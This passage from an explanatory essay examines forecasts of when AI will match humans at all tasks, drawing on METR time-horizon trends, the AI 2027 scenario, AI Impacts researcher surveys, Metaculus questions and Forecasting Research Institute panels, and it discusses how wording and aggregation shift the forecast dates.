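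In December 2025 the group published a new model that put fully automated coding about three years later than its April 2025 forecast. In an update in April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague took the horizon's doubling time to be 4 to 4.5 months and moved their dates earlier. Forecasters could reasonably make such changes without changing their view of what parity requires. If ten doublings remain, shortening each from seven months to four brings the date forward by two and a half years.

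Early in 2026 it also graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and concluded that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace during 2025. If everything continued at that pace, an event the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen in about May 2029.

Other assessments of the scenario differ widely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the world several months ahead of it, based on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Naam calculates that the real tasks OpenAI's agents can reliably finish are less than a hundredth as long as the scenario estimates. The scenario assumed that research speed and task length would rise together. If AI can double the pace of research while still failing at many half-hour jobs, task length may be a poor guide to when research takes off, which may happen well before parity.

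### Whether the trend will bend

The next table shows how long it would take to reach each target from 16 hours if the first doubling takes four months and later ones get shorter, stay the same or get longer.

| Each doubling, compared with the one before | Working month | Working year | 40-year career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 12 months | 21 months | 29 months |
| The same | 14 months | 28 months | 49 months |
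| 10% longer | 15 months | 38 months | 89 months |

After a year the three trends are hardly distinguishable, since the interval for Mythos Preview alone is equivalent to 11 months of growth. But the dates at which they reach tasks as long as a whole career are five years apart. We can't yet tell from the data which trend we are on, so forecasters have to argue about causes.

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series of essays on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One reason to agree is that some recent gains came from a change that companies can make only once. They trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A company that spends 1 percent of its training computation on reinforcement learning can increase that amount a hundredfold within the same budget. After that, the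 amount can grow only as fast as the budget. Longer tasks also make this training more expensive, as in Cotra's forecast.

The budget is also limited by money, chips and electricity. Suppose that half of the horizon's growth comes from using more computing power, and that computing power stops growing because companies can't get enough power stations or chip factories built. The doubling time would go from four months to eight, and the horizon would reach a working year in November 2030 instead of July 2028. The delay could be even longer, since researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms.

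The case for a speed-up is that AI now helps to improve AI. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. By that rule, a rise of 15 points a year would double the horizon every four months, and a rise 1.9 times as fast would double it roughly every two months.

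Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself urged caution about that result, because the index covers work that is easy to verify and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Such scores can rise faster even if OpenAI's agents are hardly more dependable than before. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano trace much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs, which leaves open how much of it AI caused.

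Extrapolation has sometimes been too cautious as well. Researchers have measured how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they forecast that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. That September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that the new model's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The tasks were again nearly too easy to give a firm figure, but even the low end of the wider range, 8 minutes, was above the forecast for 2028.

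Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so it makes little sense to say that ability itself is growing exponentially or levelling off. Going from one minute to two may be a much smaller or much larger step than going from one month to two. Changing the scale doesn't change when machines reach a target, but it changes which trend looks like a straight line, and people tend to extend trends that look straight.

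Much therefore depends on whether any of the limits will take effect soon. During eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR saw no evidence of serious limits in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

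## What experts and forecasters say when asked

Estimating the date of parity from a trend requires judging how far to extend the trend and whether it will speed up or slow down. Surveys collect these judgements from people who know the field.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace has led four surveys of AI researchers for AI Impacts. AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at two leading conferences, and from 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal.

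In the main question, respondents estimate the date of HLMI. They are told to consider what is feasible, not what companies will adopt, and to ignore cases where being human is the point, such as sitting on a jury. They are also told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", which excludes several of Chalmers's defeaters. A respondent who expected a nuclear war, for example, would have to leave it out of the estimate.

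A smaller group in each survey instead estimated when machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Median date, every task (HLMI) | Years away | Median date, every occupation | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

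The 2016 survey is the subject of Grace's *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. The next two appear in Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in October 2025. AI Impacts published the results of the latest survey only in September 2026, and the figures here come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). (For 2022 an early report, Grace's *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, had 2059 instead of 2060.)

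By the moving-date test, HLMI is approaching. Its date hardly moved in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in 14 months and another 5 years earlier in the next 14. But the date for all occupations moved 28 years later in the six years to 2022. In that year, someone could have used the same survey to argue that parity was getting closer or that its date was moving almost five years later each year. Both dates have moved earlier since then.

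Repeated moves in one direction suggest a flaw in the forecasts, because anyone who can predict that next year's forecast will be earlier has a reason to make this year's earlier too. Three moves are too few to establish a pattern, and ChatGPT's release in late 2022 probably explains much of the largest one. Still, a date before 2042 would not be surprising in a survey taken today, because the latest answers are two years old and predate GPT-5.

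Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled experts in 2012 and 2013 and got a median of 2040 to 2050, close to the most recent date from AI Impacts. This makes the long-run change in forecasts look smaller, but they defined "HLMI" as a machine that could do *most* professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar than doing every task at lower cost.

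The researchers did not expect parity to bring superintelligence quickly. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions two years after HLMI, and a 60 percent chance after thirty years. But when Grace and colleagues presented the argument that AI doing AI research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly right. Those answers are consistent only if a tenfold speed-up can take a long time to produce such machines, or takes a long time to start.

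### How the wording moves the date

In 2023, the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the automation of all occupations were 69 years apart, although the two questions describe nearly the same event. HLMI means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so those machines could do it too. The automation of all occupations should therefore come no later than HLMI.

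Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences in the questionnaire. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

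The second difference seems more important. People who have just pictured the job that is hardest to automate are answering a question about *T*, the date when machines match the last ability on the list. People who read "every task" may be thinking of typical tasks, or of AI in general. If so, 2098 could be closer than 2042 to what respondents believe about strict parity. It could also be too late, because people who have just thought about the hardest case may exaggerate its difficulty. Grace admitted in 2022 that leaving the answers about occupations out of the headline date biased it.

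Another experiment in the survey changed only the form of the question. Half the respondents estimated how likely HLMI was within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The others estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. A person with consistent beliefs would give the same forecast either way. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance within 20 years should answer "50 percent" to one question and "20 years" to the other.

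Respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities reached 50 percent after 34 years, in 2057. Those who were given probabilities and asked for years reached it after 17, in 2040. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the respondents can't explain the gap. Perhaps unsure people give cautious probabilities when asked for a probability and modest round numbers when asked for years. The 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

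The shift is still there despite this problem. AI Impacts used both forms of the question in each survey, and even the later of the two answers in 2023 was a shorter wait than the combined answer in 2022. The surveys are therefore better evidence of which way opinion is moving than of a particular date.

Researchers in the 2023 survey also estimated what fraction of the way to human level their own area had come since they joined it, which gives an indirect estimate of the date. If someone joined 10 years ago and thinks the area has since covered a third of the distance, it would need another 20 years at the same pace. The median result was 19 years, fairly close to the direct answer of 24, although this method doesn't account for any acceleration and covers only the areas the respondents work in.

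### How thousands of answers become one year

The median date from AI Impacts is not the answer of the middle respondent. Each person supplies three points, each with a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ through them, which gives person *i*'s probability that the event has happened by year *t*. They then average the curves and look for the year when the average reaches one-half:

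$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)=\frac12$$

Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps need choices that can change the result. In an invented example, five people each believe in a constant hazard rate, with median waits of 10, 15, 20, 200 and 200 years. The middle person expects to wait 20 years, but the average of the five curves reaches 50 percent only after about 31 years because the two people with 200-year medians lower it. Both numbers are valid, the first as a typical respondent's view and the second as what someone who trusts all five equally should think.

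### What counts as AGI on Metaculus and on the expert panel

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast, and it combines the forecasts into a running estimate. Two of its questions are about AGI, and each lists the tests a system must pass.

The easier one asks about "weakly general AI". A single system has to do four things:

- pass a text-based Turing test;
- work out what the pronouns refer to in at least 90 percent of a set of tricky sentences;
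- beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams;
- explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question is about the first "general AI system". Its Turing test lasts two hours, with judges who are trying to expose the machine and can send images and sound. The system must also do well in every subject of a large academic test and solve programming problems like those used in job interviews. Given a suitable robot body, it must also assemble a complicated model car from the instructions.

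In late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second. The easier question may still be open because it limits the number of SAT exams in a model's training data. Today's models can do far harder mathematics, but their developers train them on so much text that the text probably includes more than ten of these exams.

The date for the harder question was 2062 in 2020, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). Grace and colleagues give Metaculus dates of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. The date then moved later, to 2032. The wait had fallen from 42 years to about 6, then stopped shrinking for a year or so, though one move this small could easily be noise.

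The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, along with members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on short-range questions). In its survey of April and May 2026, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. To count as AGI, a system had to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

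Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80 percent chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then roughly

$$0.8\times0.5=0.4,$$

so without the assumption the median date is later than 2050. It falls where the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent, since 0.8 × 0.625 is one-half. (Multiplying medians from separate questions is only approximate.)

The panel's criterion is also unusual, because AGI counts as having arrived when most panelists agree that it has, and people can disagree for years about a machine in front of them. AI researchers already disagree about whether AGI exists. The news site Cybernews polled 103 of them between 1 and 9 October 2026, and 22 percent said that it did, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual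 tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. A further 24 percent expected it within two years and 19 percent in three to five, which puts the median between 2029 and 2031. Even for a random sample, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points on a result near one-half. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. Just over half the researchers thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18 percent must have held that view while saying that AGI was here or would be within five years.

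Forecasts of what a panel will say are easy to misreport. In 2025 the institute asked its panelists what share of them would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23 percent. An early version of the report described this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeats that reading in a summary. The two are different, because someone certain that exactly 23 percent of panelists would choose the rapid scenario would see no chance of a majority choosing it. The institute corrected the wording after a reader objected, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

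### How much of the spread comes from definitions

| Forecast | What machines must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass four tests, none physical | August 2028 |
| Cybernews poll | A wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Harder tests, plus the model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, every task | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 |
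| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical jobs | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | Every job, better and more cheaply | 2098 |

The forecast date for the easier Metaculus question and the date given by the institute's experts are about 22 years apart. The two Metaculus questions account for slightly over four of those years. Both are on the same site and have about the same number of forecasters, so this gap is almost certainly due to their definitions. Another three years separate the superforecasters' date from the experts'. Both groups answered the same question, so this gap reflects who was answering. The remaining 14 or 15 years, between Metaculus's date for general AI and the superforecasters' date for AGI, reflect both differing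 definitions and differing forecasters, and nobody can cleanly separate the two.

Stricter definitions can't explain all the differences between the dates. HLMI is at least as hard as the institute's AGI in most respects, since it includes physical work and has a condition about cost. If definitions explained everything, HLMI would have the later date, but its date is eight years earlier. The gap must come from differences in who was asked, how the questions were worded, or the need for a majority of the panel to agree.

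In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander distinguishes between when AI will be able to do most knowledge work and when it will actually do it. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2034. He then gives even odds that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within another ten years, or around 2044.

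### Who answers and who gains

Of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its surveys, 17 percent responded in 2022, 15 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in the latest survey, for which it sent 19,874 invitations. The responses alone prove little about the views of those who didn't reply. If half of a 10 percent sample expects HLMI by some date, the share among all those invited could in principle be anywhere from 5 to 95 percent.

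The case for trusting the sample is therefore indirect. Grace explains in *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that AI Impacts paid participants, and that 95 percent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Only 7.6 percent of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive, so few were enthusiasts. People whose first degree was from Asia were less likely than average to respond and expected HLMI earlier, so a more balanced sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

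Other gaps in the sample are harder to measure. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined to answer because he thought they assumed AI was an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If his view is typical of sceptics about HLMI, their absence would make the published date too early. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less, and they may well expect earlier dates, which would make the published date too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that people who choose AI as a career are more optimistic about its potential to begin with.

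Leaders of AI companies give much earlier dates for human-level AI, from 2026 to 2029 according to Wladawsky-Berger. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fall far short of what these leaders warn about. There is good reason to discount the leaders' dates, because a near date helps a company raise money and hire people. But they also see new models months before anyone else. The best way to weigh these two facts is to check whether their predictions come true, and 2026, the earliest date, has arrived without a machine that equals people at everything.

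Academics have their own reasons to lean one way. A researcher who predicts AGI too early looks foolish within a few years, while one who predicts it too late may never have to answer for it. (The question that respondents skipped most often in 2023 was when machines could do the job of an AI researcher, though nine in ten did answer it.)

### Forecasts that people can already score

Forecasters can't use practice to get better at predicting parity, but people can score shorter-term forecasts about AI. Several that have come due suggest that experts underestimated its progress.

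In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The top quarter of experts said 81 percent and the bottom quarter said 30 percent. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and the proof of November 2026 seems to fulfil the forecast. Forecasts are commonly scored by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens, so a perfect score is 0. The median expert scores 0.16, the top quarter about 0.04 and the bottom quarter 0.49.

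The timing was more surprising than those scores suggest. A 60 percent chance over 15 years is about 6 percent a year if the chance is the same each year, and the event came roughly a year after the forecast. One event can't show that the experts were badly calibrated, since events with a 6 percent chance sometimes happen.

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 made a related error. They expected AI to write a best-selling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem, but the mathematics came first.

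The forecasts of METR's time horizon are more informative because they are numerical. When the institute's 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which was the pace before 2024. Doubling every four months would give about 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

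The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when a model would manage eight-hour tasks at that success rate. Experts said 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings. A forecaster who gave both of the experts' median answers would be expecting each doubling to take about seven months in 2026 and 29 to 39 months after that. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, but it seems at least as likely that many of them answered the second question without working out what their first answer implied.

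METR's tasks are now too easy to give a reliable result for 2026, but the chart-based estimates that Naam compared with companies' own data are about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google. If those estimates are roughly right, both groups' forecasts were much too low. The institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

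The scored forecasts support moving the experts' date of 2050 earlier, but by less than their errors might suggest, because nearly all the forecasts concern mathematics, coding and other work that software can check. Experts who misjudge those abilities could still be right about parity if the last abilities on the list improve slowly. Naam's figure of 16 minutes for real research at OpenAI suggests that a forecaster who was wrong about the benchmark may still have been roughly right about the work it is meant to represent.

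### Why a larger pile of predictions adds little

It is easy to collect the thousands of predictions that some articles about the Singularity cite to claim authority. The four AI Impacts surveys have 5,448 respondents in total, and the two Metaculus questions have about 3,700 forecasters, many of whom probably answered both. Together that makes over 9,000 "predictions", but they range from 2016 to 2026 and concern different events, from the SAT and the model car to the automation of every job. Averaging 2028 for one event with 2098 for another gives 2063, which is not a forecast of either event.

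Even with a single question, numbers help less than they seem to. Averages of many rough guesses can be quite accurate, as Grace and colleagues note, but this works by cancelling errors that differ from person to person. AI researchers read the same papers and see the same models, so they also make errors in common. If σ is the typical size of one person's error and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, the typical error of the average of *n* people is

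$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

If σ is 20 years and ρ is 0.2, the average of ten people's forecasts is typically off by 10.6 years, and the average of ten thousand people's by 8.9.
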